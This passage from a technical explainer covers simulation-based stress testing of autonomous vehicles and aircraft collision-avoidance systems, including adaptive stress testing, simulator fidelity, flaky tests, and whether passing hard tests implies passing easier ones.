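| Reinforcement learning | A rule that picks a disturbance for each state | Usually the current state, plus the ability to restart and to advance step by step | Training can take many runs and can be unreliable |

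Simulated annealing, a typical optimisation method, changes a disturbance sequence slightly at random and runs the simulator again. If the robustness value falls, it keeps the change. If the value rises, it keeps the change with probability exp(−β × increase), where the tester sets β. With β at 0.01 per foot, it accepts an increase of 50 feet about 61% of the time and an increase of 500 feet less than 1% of the time. Accepting some increases can help the search escape a near miss from which every small change makes the run safer. Evolutionary algorithms also reduce the risk of getting stuck, by keeping a population of sequences, combining the promising ones and altering the results at random.

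Path planning comes from robotics, where a robot has to find a route to a goal. In testing, the goal is a failure, and the planner looks for disturbances that steer the system into it. *Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT* (Bak, Betz and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to racing cars. A simulated race in June 2021 had given good reason to suspect overtaking. When the 16 autonomous cars drove alone, 14 set qualifying times within half a second of each other, but when they raced together, 12 of the 16 teams were disqualified for crashing into other cars or the wall.

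In their experiments, two cars ran the same driving software. Once per simulated second, the tester could make the opponent drive 20% faster or 20% slower than its software commanded. One minute of racing therefore allows 2⁶⁰ sequences, more than a billion billion. The search stored each state it reached as a point on a chart with two axes: how far the tested car had got around the track, and how far ahead the opponent was. It then repeated three steps:

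1. It picked a random point on the chart at which the cars were within 5% of a lap of each other.
2. It loaded the stored state nearest to that point.
3. It simulated one more second with a faster opponent and one with a slower opponent, and stored both results.

The baseline changed the opponent's speed at random and restarted only after a crash or a full lap. Bak and colleagues gave each method 2,000 seconds of simulated driving and repeated each experiment ten times. Across five planners, the tree search found 1.4 to 4.7 times as many crashes as the baseline. Many of these crashes were alike, so the researchers also grouped them by their position on the track and found that the tree search produced 1.1 to 3.0 times as many distinct crashes. For one planner, it found about 254 crashes compared with the baseline's 83, but only 31 distinct crashes compared with 28.

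The tree search helped most on the second half of the track. Random runs usually got there only when the cars were far apart, so there were few overtakes. For another planner, the tree search raised crashes in that half from 2 to 219 per experiment. Bak and colleagues could search this way because their simulator can save and load complete states. They also point out that robustness values would have been a poor guide here, because a fast racing car stays close to the edge of the track even when nothing is wrong.

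### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification may return a failure that almost never happens, such as a crash with a car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of choices. It has four main parts:

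- The state describes the system under test and its environment at one moment.
- The action is the disturbance that the search program chooses. The car's braking is not an action in this sense, because the search does not control it.
- The transition is the simulator's calculation of the next state. It depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to.
- The reward is a number that the search program receives after each step. It learns to choose disturbances that make the total as large as possible.

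The reward depends on how the run is going:

- R_E, a constant bonus, if the run ends in a failure
- −d, where d is the miss distance, if the run ends without a failure
- log p(x | s) at every other step, where p(x | s) is the likelihood of disturbance x in state s

Adding the logarithms of the likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so the failing run with the highest total reward is the most likely failing run.

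In the example of the car with three position readings, the errors follow a bell curve, so an error of z standard deviations has a log-likelihood of −z²/2, leaving out a constant that is the same for every reading. Let the miss distance be the amount by which the total error falls short of six, and let the bonus for a crash be 100.

| Errors in the three readings | Outcome | Log-likelihood | Final reward | Total |
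|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Safe | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | Safe | −1.5 | −3 | −4.5 |
| 6, 0, 0 | Crash | −18 | 100 | 82 |
| 2, 2, 2 | Crash | −6 | 100 | 94 |

The log-likelihoods of the two crashes differ by 12, so the crash caused by three moderate errors is exp(12), or about 160,000, times more likely than the one caused by a single huge error, and the search will favor it. But if the real sensor occasionally produces wildly wrong readings, the bell curve greatly underestimates the probability of the single huge error.

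The bonus has to be large enough for the best crash to outscore any harmless run. With a bonus of zero, the best crash would score −6 and the harmless run with three errors of one standard deviation would score −4.5, so the search would settle on a near miss. The reward doesn't depend on how severe a failure is, so once the search finds one, it only looks for a likelier one.

Lee and colleagues also handled simulators whose state is hidden, by identifying each state with the list of random seeds used to reach it. A seed is the value from which a random number generator starts, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If all the randomness in the simulator comes from this generator, the search can return to a state by replaying its list of seeds from the start. This also suits co-simulation, in which several connected programs make up the simulator. A ship simulator, for example, might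 have separate programs for the hull, the engine and the surrounding traffic, with no single place that stores the full state.

The search program chooses seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial runs:

1. The program starts at the beginning of the run and follows seeds it has tried before. At each point it picks the seed with the highest sum of two numbers: the average reward that followed this seed, and a bonus c√(log N/n). N is the number of visits to this point and n is the number of times the program has tried this seed there.
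2. From time to time it adds a new random seed. Under the settings Lee and colleagues used, a point with 100 visits has about 25 seeds.
3. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds the point and completes the run with random seeds.
4. It updates the averages along the path and keeps a record of the best complete run so far.

The bonus keeps the search from concentrating too early on one kind of run. With c = 100 and N = 100, a seed tried 60 times gets a bonus of 28, and one tried 5 times gets 96.

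The search outputs the list of seeds for the best run, so engineers can replay it as often as they like. If that run contains no failure, the search may have missed one.

### Searching for aircraft collisions

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the FAA was developing to replace TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. They counted a near mid-air collision, as defined by the formula above, as a failure.

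The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The search controlled how they flew when they had no instruction, and how they turned or changed speed while following one. Its disturbance model for these manoeuvres came from radar records of US air traffic. The sensors had no random noise.

The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, using 2,000 runs for each situation, and in 25 of 100 with three aircraft, using 1,000 runs for each. In a separate two-aircraft comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. These rates are not accident rates, because the researchers chose starting situations that were likely to be dangerous and the search then made them worse.

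Many of the two-aircraft failures involved delays in the pilots' responses. In one, an aircraft was instructed to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before its pilot reacted. The pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but the pilot again needed time to respond. This encounter had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ under the disturbance model. Engineers can use this density to rank comparable runs, but not to say how often such an encounter will happen, because a density is not a probability.

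One failure involving three aircraft exposed a weakness in how the aircraft coordinate. They exchange messages in pairs so that one of each pair climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they pass above and below it. But all three can receive conflicting messages, for example if A is to pass above B, B above C and C above A. In this failure, all three were then given the same vertical speed and closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it, which is some evidence that the search finds real design faults as well as artefacts of the simulation.

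In other encounters, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one suddenly accelerated towards the other. Real pilots are less likely to make this blunder because they receive a warning about nearby traffic before any instruction to manoeuvre. The simulator omitted these warnings, so Lee and colleagues judged such failures to be even rarer than their model predicted. ACAS X could guard against them by intervening earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts.

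A variant called differential adaptive stress testing searches for encounters in which the system under test fails but a baseline system does not. Two simulators receive the same seeds, one running the system under test and the other running the baseline. The reward is high when the system under test fails and the baseline keeps the aircraft far apart. Once the two systems give different instructions, the aircraft fly differently and the same seed may produce different manoeuvres, so the later parts of the two runs are not an exact comparison.

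The search covered 2,700 two-aircraft situations and kept the ten best runs from each, for a total of 27,000.

| System under test | Baseline | Runs with a near mid-air collision | Starting situations they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The number of starting situations is probably the fairer comparison, since several of the ten runs from one situation may be nearly identical. Neither column measures the relative risk of the two systems. For that, Lee and colleagues cite conventional simulations of up to 75 million encounters, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54%. The differential search is useful for finding the exceptions, where ACAS X does worse. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, and in one set of simulated encounters it gave 52% fewer alerts. But when two aircraft approached each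 other, both with vertical speeds above 70 feet per second, the later alert left too little time.

### Pedestrians and flight plans

The crossing experiment by Koren and colleagues compared the tree search with seeds to deep reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network takes the relative positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrians and chooses the disturbances. The score measured how far the disturbances were from their expected values, and a score closer to zero meant a more likely collision.

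| Pedestrians | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, neural network | Score, tree search | Score, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, starting 2 m from the lane centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One, starting 4 m from the lane centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

In all three scenarios, the neural network found collisions that were more likely than those the tree search found. The tree search did worse partly because a seed sets all the disturbances in a time step together, so the search could not reduce the sensor errors to exactly zero. When Koren and colleagues left the sensor errors out of the score, the tree search's results improved to −71, −15 and −104, but were still worse than the neural network's.

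The difference in speed is less clear. Koren and colleagues write that the network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as the tree search, but their figures for the second scenario give 43%. They also multiplied the tree search's average number of steps to a collision by 100, to represent the repetitions needed for confidence in the result. Without this factor, the tree search took about 18,500 steps to find a collision in the second scenario, while the network took 800,000. The network was still faster in the other two scenarios, by factors of about 6 and 16. The tree search may be better for a tester who only wants to find any collision in an easy case.

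Adaptive stress testing can also work on software that does not act step by step. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested a program that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. The search chose the waypoints and winds one after another, but ran the program only once the flight plan was complete. The program failed if the length it stated for a turn differed by more than 10 feet from the length calculated from the turn's radius and angle. For example, a quarter-circle with a radius of 10,000 feet should be about 15,708 feet long.

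Each method ran the program 5,000 times on flight plans with 12 waypoints:

| Method | Failing runs | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | Run 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Run 249 |
| Random simulation | 5 | Run 128 |
| Sampling from a database of existing routes | 0 | None |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly adjusts its input probabilities so that inputs like those in the worst runs so far become more likely. Engineers also use it to estimate failure probabilities. The developers usually went through the route database.

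Once the search found a failure, it kept producing variations on it, so the 4,394 failures represent a smaller number of separate faults. Many were caused by two waypoints at the same position. The search also found failures that the other methods missed, in which the waypoints were close together but not at the same position. In one, they were about 486 feet apart, and the program extended a turn roughly 3 nautical miles past where it should have ended.

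Moss and colleagues also report that these failures were more likely than those found by random simulation. How much more likely is uncertain, because their published formula for relative likelihood does not produce the values in their results. The tests also do not show that an aircraft would have flown the faulty turn. To show that, the researchers would have to run the failures through the complete flight management system.

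### Unavoidable crashes and repeated finds

In two of the three crossing scenarios, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian, who had turned towards the car. A crash that no driver could have avoided does not help an engineer improve the car, but the basic reward does not distinguish it from other crashes. The other common fault, seen in the flight-plan study, is that the search keeps finding the same failure.

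Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the reward to address both. Against unavoidable crashes, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that define a safe distance and the proper response when the distance becomes too small. For one vehicle following another with no reaction delay, the safe distance is

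d = v₁²/(2b) − v₂²/(2b),

where v₁ is the speed of the vehicle behind, v₂ is the speed of the one in front and b is the braking deceleration. With the study's value of 6.86 metres per second squared, a car at 12.5 metres per second must stay at least 2.4 metres behind one at 11.1.

The modified search counts a collision as a failure only if the car responded improperly for more than a set fraction of the run. The researchers trained one search with the original reward and one with the modified reward, and took 1,000 disturbance sequences from each. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. With the modified reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision and, in most of them, for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian in front of it.

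The result depends on the numbers in the rules. If the formula allowed for a reaction time of half a second, the safe distance in the example above would rise from 2.4 to 9.7 metres, and the search would count more collisions as the car's fault. The rules may also exclude collisions that the car could have avoided. A pedestrian may be at fault for walking into the side of a moving car, but a more cautious car might have slowed down and prevented the injury.

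Against repeated finds, the researchers added a bonus for failures that differ from earlier ones. The program divides each path into the same number of segments, finds the average position in each segment, and then averages the distances between corresponding positions on two paths. They tested this on two cars approaching a crossing with two pedestrians, where a failure meant coming too close:

| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward with the bonus |
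|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car comes too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

In the same number of iterations, the search with the bonus found two types of failure that the search with the original reward had missed. Both may indicate faults in the driving software. Pedestrians still caused 15 of the 25 failures, because this version of the reward did not depend on who was to blame. The 2019 study left combining the two changes for later work.

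### Plausible traffic and whole scenes

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar idea of validity into a search for failures on a two-lane motorway. A learned program drives one other car and can change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. It earns a reward of 30 for a valid collision and a penalty for an invalid one. A collision is invalid if the other car cut in or braked when it was already too close, or accelerated into the tested car from behind. A program checks these rules, written in signal temporal logic, on the recording of each collision, so the logic serves as the test oracle.

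The learned program trains on a fairly narrow range of starting positions, so a second stage uses an evolutionary algorithm to vary the starting positions, lanes and speeds. It replays the other car's successful manoeuvres in these new situations, while the tested car responds to each one anew. With the same number of tests, the two stages together found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the learned program alone. They also found about 20% more groups of similar failures than a version that ran both stages in parallel. For each of the two driving controllers tested, the method sorted roughly 200 distinct failures into about 12 groups, few enough for an engineer to examine by hand.

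"Valid" has a fairly permissive meaning in this study. When both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the safe-distance formula that Humeniuk and colleagues use requires a gap of only 10 metres. The formula assumes that the tested car reacts within 0.2 seconds and can brake as hard as the car in front. A controller that meets these assumptions could avoid the collision, so the failure reveals a weakness, although many human drivers would still call the other car's manoeuvre reckless. The simulator is two-dimensional and contained only these two cars, so it could not reveal failures involving cameras or a third vehicle.

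Most of these searches vary movements within a fixed scene. In March 2026, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues proposed searching over the scene itself in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*. They argue that testers cannot freely choose what a camera sees at each moment, because that depends on where the car has already driven. Testers can instead choose the surroundings, and the simulator then produces the matching images.

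Their method, meta-planning, stores each scene with the car's run through it. The search makes a small change to a stored scene and recalculates only the part of the run that the change affects. For example, if it moves an obstacle near the end of a road, the drive stays the same until the obstacle comes into view. The researchers can then use the same kind of tree search as in the racing experiments, but change the scene instead of an opponent's speed.

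Meta-planning also removes a restriction of ordinary path planning, which checks partial runs and so suits requirements that a system meets until something goes wrong. A requirement to reach a destination is different because the system does not meet it until the end of the run. Meta-planning always evaluates complete runs, so it can handle both kinds. Elimelech and colleagues report that it performed better than the alternatives they tried in experiments on a simulated car with a neural-network controller that had to avoid obstacles.

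A search over scenes still depends on the objects and changes that its designers provide. Generative models, such as the programs described earlier that produce collisions or alter road images, can add to these. If a model has learned from recorded traffic, the search can vary the model's inputs instead of setting every car's acceleration separately, and more of the resulting scenes should resemble real driving. However, the model may rarely or never produce situations that are missing from the recordings.

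## Does a test result carry over to the road and to untested situations?

A search finds failures in a simulator, but engineers want to use those results to predict how the real car will behave. If the car passes the hardest tests, they also want to conclude that it can handle easier situations that nobody tested. Researchers have found in experiments that the assumptions behind both inferences often fail.

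### Where a simulator differs from the road

A simulator has to produce the data the car's sensors would have recorded. Simulated lidar may return fewer points from a pedestrian than real lidar does, and a computer-generated image may lack the glare and dirt of a real one. The driving software may then detect the pedestrian earlier or later than it would on the road.

The simulator also has to calculate how the car moves and how quickly its computer responds. At the crossing, slightly weaker brakes or a short extra delay would add metres to the stopping distance.

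Simulations also simplify other road users. A simulated pedestrian usually follows a programmed path, whereas a real one may jump back or freeze when the car gets close. This is a separate problem from errors in the disturbance model, which are errors about how likely each movement is.

Inaccuracies like these lead to two kinds of mistake. A false failure is a collision in the simulator that would not happen on the road. It wastes engineers' time and may lead them to change software that was working. A missed failure is a simulated pass in a situation where the real car would crash. It is more dangerous because nobody investigates a test that the car passed.

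One wrong simulator setting can both hide real failures and create false ones. If the simulated brakes are too strong, the simulated car stops for a pedestrian whom the real car would hit. In another run, the same brakes may stop the car so abruptly that the vehicle behind hits it, although on the road that vehicle would have had time to stop.

### Repeating simulated tests on a track

The most direct check is to repeat simulated tests with a real car. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports doing this at GoMentum Station, a test facility in California, after building a detailed digital copy of its streets. The car ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. It turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then walked on. On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

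The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so this allowed very little room in front. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe. The researchers chose seven tests and ran each of them several times on the track:

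| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulation and track results agreed in 19 of the 23 runs, or 83%. This overstates how useful the simulation was, because predicting that every run would be safe would have been right 17 times. A more informative measure is the share of runs that were unsafe, which was 62.5% when the simulation had predicted danger and 6.7% when it had not. The simulation was therefore a good guide to which tests were worth running. This matters because about eight people needed half a day to set up the track equipment, and each run then took 10 to 15 minutes.

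The individual results were much less reliable. One test that was safe in simulation, with a minimum distance of 5.85 metres, produced a very near miss at 1.94 metres on its first track run. In another test, the minimum distance varied from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs.

Even when a test was unsafe both in simulation and on the track, the cause was not always the same. In one run of a test predicted to fail, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, and the car crept forward and hit it. In another run of the same test, the software switched back and forth between giving way and going first. An engineer who fixed only the fault seen in one run could leave the other in place.

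Some of the disagreement arose because the track equipment could not start the dummy automatically, so someone watched a countdown and triggered it by hand. To remove this error, Fremont and colleagues measured the dummy's actual motion in four runs and used it to simulate each run five more times. Averaged over a whole run, the car's real and simulated paths still differed by about as much as two paths a constant 0.9 to 1.4 metres apart. Repeated simulations of the same run differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 metres on the same scale.

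The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly account for a slight uphill slope. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough for simulation alone to support guarantees about the real car. Their experiment covered one manoeuvre with software from January 2019, so the percentages do not describe simulators in general.

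### When simulators disagree with each other

Comparing two simulators is much cheaper than renting a test track, and when they disagree about a test, at least one of them is wrong. They can also agree and both be wrong, for example because neither simulates wet leaves on the road.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran the same lane-keeping software in three simulators, on the same 70-metre road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. Across their experiments, only 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator also occurred in the others. When the search ran every test in two simulators and favoured failures that occurred in both, the share rose to 70%.

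The remaining failures may still be real. If only one of three simulators models tyre grip well, a skid that occurs only in that simulator may be the most realistic result. Discarding every failure on which simulators disagree reduces the number of false failures but can cause real ones to be missed.

The newest work compares simple simulators with detailed ones. A simple simulator gives the driving software the exact position of every object and uses a rough formula for the car's movement. A detailed one models the physics more fully and may also generate the sensor data. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both kinds. The results matched in 78.5% of the scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and in 62.3% for another, FrenetiX.

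Nearly all of this agreement was on passes, and the simple simulator was a poor guide to failures, which matter most. The two simulators agreed on a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, and fewer than 10% of the failures in the simple simulator also occurred in the detailed one. A program that called every scenario safe would therefore have matched the detailed simulator more often than the simple simulator did. Sorokin and colleagues write that the simple simulator missed failures more often than it produced false ones, but the error rates they report imply the opposite.

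One method trains a program to predict from a scenario's settings, such as the car's speed, whether a simple simulator and a detailed one will agree. It runs the scenario in the simple simulator if agreement seems likely and in the detailed one otherwise. In an emergency-braking scenario with a pedestrian, a three-hour search with this method found an average of 247 failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches that used only the detailed simulator found 76, and those that used only the simple one found 17.

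However, most of the gain may come simply from mixing the simulators. The trained program's advantage over choosing between them at random was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. The method also missed failures. When the researchers took a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% of the emergency-braking tests and 16% of the FrenetiX tests failed. The comparison didn't include a real car, so even a confirmed failure may not occur on the road.

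### Tests that change their result when rerun

A test may also give different results when repeated in the same simulator. Software engineers call such a test flaky. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), 1% to 5% of the simulated tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many of Apollo's failures were not completely reproducible. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between runs with the same starting conditions in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

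*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes of flaky test results for a simulated mobile robot, including the physics engine, rounding, the order in which programs run, image processing and message delays. Rounding matters because a computer may get slightly different results when it adds the same numbers in a different order. With standard 64-bit numbers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If several processors share the work, the order can depend on which one finishes first. A difference this small usually disappears, but it can determine whether the software detects a pedestrian in one image or the next.

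Results can vary between runs of the same test even when the simulator is deterministic. Fremont and colleagues used a deterministic simulator, but five simulations of the same test gave different paths. The variation must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. The lift simulation in the 2026 study is also deterministic, but the software that assigns lifts to passengers includes a random search, so it may send a different lift each time.

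Flaky tests make it hard to tell whether a repair worked. Suppose a collision occurs in 60% of identical runs. If an engineer changes the software and reruns the test once, there is a 40% chance of seeing no collision even if the change did nothing. The chance of five passes in a row would be about 1%. If the collision occurred in 10% of runs, the engineer would need 29 passes in a row to reduce that chance below 5%.

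They also interfere with methods that rely on exact replay, such as the tree search with random seeds. If the result changes by chance, a program that shortens a failing log by removing messages may discard a message that caused the failure or keep one that did not.

Testers can make a simulator more repeatable by fixing its random seeds and running its components in a set order. This helps with debugging, but message delays in the real car will still vary, so if a simulated test passes every time because the delay is always the same, testers also need to try other delays. Fremont and colleagues suggest treating the variation between identical runs as a result, because large differences may mean the driving software is too sensitive to small changes.

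### From hard situations to easier ones

Even a perfect simulator could run only some of the possible situations. Testers often concentrate on the hardest ones and assume that a car that passes them will also pass easier ones. That assumption is reasonable for an aircraft wing, because damage grows with load. But driving software can switch to a different manoeuvre when the situation becomes easier, and the new manoeuvre may be worse.

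Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) relied on this assumption in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They calculated the most critical version of a traffic situation and treated a pass there as evidence for the less critical versions. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* and found that several driving systems violated it.

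Their test situations are simple. The tested car wants to cross or join a road on which another car has priority and is approaching at the speed limit. A stationary vehicle may stand further along the tested car's route. The tested car can either wait or go first. Going first is safe if

T ≤ x_a/v and B ≤ x_f.

T is the time the tested car needs to reach the point where the paths meet, x_a is the other car's distance from that point, and v is the other car's speed. B is the distance the tested car needs to stop after passing the point, and x_f is the distance from the point to the stationary vehicle. The first condition gives the shortest safe gap, x_a = vT. A test at that gap is the most critical one in which the tested car can still go first.

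Li and colleagues call one situation less critical than another if every safe response to the harder situation is also safe in the easier one. For example, if the tested car can safely go first when the other car is 45 metres away, it can do the same at 54 metres. They call a car rational if it passes the less critical tests whenever it passes a more critical one.

A made-up example shows how a car can fail to be rational. Suppose the tested car is moving at 5 metres per second and has to travel 20 metres to clear the other car's path. The other car approaches at a constant 15 metres per second. The tested car's software waits when the gap is very short, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared when the gap is fairly short, and keeps the car's speed constant when the gap seems comfortable.

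| Distance of the other car | Time until it arrives | Response of the tested car | Time to get clear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 2.0 s | Waits | – | Pass |
| 45 m | 3.0 s | Accelerates | 2.6 s | Pass |
| 54 m | 3.6 s | Keeps its speed | 4.0 s | Collision |
| 75 m | 5.0 s | Keeps its speed | 4.0 s | Pass |

With a gap of 54 metres, the car would have been clear with a second to spare if it had accelerated as it did at 45 metres. A tester who tried only a difficult gap of 45 metres and an easy one of 75 would see two passes and miss the collision between them.

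Another reason the pass at 75 metres is weak evidence is that the car only had to keep going. Li and colleagues give the example of two cars that approach a junction at the same constant speed. If the danger zone extends 5 metres on either side of the meeting point, the cars can collide only if their distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. Otherwise, a car will pass the test even if it ignores the other one. Li and colleagues therefore recommend situations in which the tested car will fail unless it changes its speed.

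### Consistency during a manoeuvre

Testers often also assume that a car will continue in the same way if a new test starts from a state it passed through in an earlier one. For example, suppose a car brakes from 30 metres per second, slows through 27.5 metres per second and stops safely. Testers might conclude that it would also stop safely if it began braking at 27.5 metres per second from the position where it reached that speed. Li and colleagues call a car determinate if this assumption holds.

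If braking is constant, a test in which a car stops successfully also covers every lower speed the car passes through, because a car that started braking at that speed would need the same remaining distance. For example, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. After the first 12 metres it has slowed to 27.5 metres per second and needs another 63 metres, the same distance as a car that begins braking at 27.5 metres per second.

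Determinacy is different from determinism, which means that the same test always gives the same result. A car may respond identically every time it starts a test at 27.5 metres per second and still brake differently when it reaches that speed while slowing down.

The CARLA simulator's built-in autopilot shows the problem when accelerating. In one test, it started at 5 metres per second, 11.05 metres before the meeting point, with the other car 27.6 metres away. It accelerated, crossed in front of the other car and stopped in time behind a stationary vehicle. After the first 2.7 metres of this run, it had reached 6.3 metres per second and the other car was 20.75 metres from the meeting point. When the researchers started a new test from exactly that state, the autopilot accelerated less and the two cars collided.

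### Results for eight autopilots

Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots in simulations of merging, lane changes, and junctions with yield signs or traffic lights. Four were modular, with separate components for tasks such as detecting objects and planning a path. The other four were end-to-end systems, in which a learned model performs most of these tasks.

| Autopilot | Type | Failures in easier tests after passing a harder one | Determinate when braking? | Determinate when accelerating? |
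|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | 3.9% of lane changes | No | No |
| Autoware | Modular | None found | No | No |
| Carla | Modular | None found | No | No |
| LGSVL | Modular | None found | Yes | No |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | 1.7% of merges, 3.8% of lane changes | No | No |
| MILE | End-to-end | 7.3% at traffic lights | No | No |
| Transfuser | End-to-end | 4.2% of merges | No | No |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | 4.9% of merges | No | No |

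Five of the eight autopilots, including all four end-to-end systems, failed some easier tests after passing a harder one. Apollo also waited in 12.7% of merging tests when it could safely have gone first. The researchers chose tests that concentrate on difficult gaps, so these percentages do not predict how often the cars would crash in ordinary traffic.

An autopilot without such failures is not necessarily safe, because a car that fails both the hard and the easy versions of a test does not contradict the assumption of rationality. The most common fault was going first when the gap was too short, which all eight autopilots did in some tests. Autoware did so in 61.2% of tests at junctions with yield signs. LGSVL failed at traffic lights from all four starting states, however far away the other vehicles were.

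Irrational failures are fairly rare, which makes flaky tests a concern. If a car crashes in 5% of identical runs at every gap, a tester who runs each test once will sometimes see a pass at a short gap and a crash at a longer one. The tester would wrongly conclude that the car handles the longer gap worse. Repeating both tests would usually show whether the software is inconsistent or the result was due to chance.

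Some of the inconsistency in braking may come from a physical delay before the brakes take effect, which a car that is already braking has passed. For Apollo, stopping from 27.5 metres per second took 26.0 metres more when the car began braking at that speed than when it had slowed down from 30. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres. A car at 27.5 metres per second travels 26 metres in 0.95 seconds, so a delay of about that length could account for Apollo's result.

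If that is the cause, speed and position do not fully describe the car's state. Testers could add the current brake pressure to the description and begin the new test with the brakes already applied. Still, anyone who estimates a stopping distance by cutting off the first part of a longer braking run could be wrong by more than five car lengths at motorway speed.

Changes that should make no difference can also alter an autopilot's decision. In one merging test, LMDrive joined the road ahead of a car 35 metres from the meeting point. When a second car followed 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both. The second car should not have mattered if there was enough room to merge ahead of the first. Waiting was safe here, but testers cannot assume that an autopilot will behave the same way when irrelevant traffic is added.

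### Designing a car so that tests cover more

Li and colleagues recommend designing autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start. Developers could make an autopilot determinate by having its software repeatedly apply one fixed rule that calculates the next state from the current state of the car and its surroundings, as traditional controllers often do. The autopilot would then continue in the same way from a given state, however it had reached that state.

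Two assumptions about the tested car could greatly reduce the number of tests. Each test situation has four variables: the tested car's distance and speed, and the distances of the approaching car and the stationary vehicle. With 100 values for each, that makes 100 million combinations. If the car is rational, testers need to try only the shortest safe gaps for each combination of its own distance and speed, which leaves 10,000 tests. If it is also determinate, they can start every test at the greatest distance, which leaves 100.

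They can reduce the number further, perhaps to ten well-chosen speeds, if the car's braking and acceleration change steadily with speed. A car that passes at 10 and 12 metres per second should then also pass at 11, provided the gaps are long enough for the whole range.

These savings depend on knowing that the car is rational and determinate. Engineers need to prove this from the design, because establishing it by testing would require running the easier tests that the method is meant to avoid. Li and colleagues consider such a proof possible in principle for traditional designs but find it difficult to imagine for end-to-end AI systems. Testing those systems at many intermediate gaps is more realistic, although it cannot rule out a failure at a gap between two tested ones.

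The method also covers only simple conflicts, in which one car approaches at the speed limit, other drivers obey the rules, the tested car has no mechanical faults, and the road has no construction sites. In other situations, testers often cannot rank tests by difficulty. To find the shortest safe gap, engineers must measure how the car brakes and accelerates, and those measurements contain errors.

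A software update can also undo behaviour that earlier tests confirmed. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) search for situations in which the old and new versions differ in how badly they break an expected relation between two tests. For example, a small change to the surroundings might make the new version brake much later but hardly affect the old one. In experiments with InterFuser, their method found a larger number of distinct, severe differences than simpler searches did. Because the method compares versions, it can overlook a fault that both share.

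### The power cut in San Francisco

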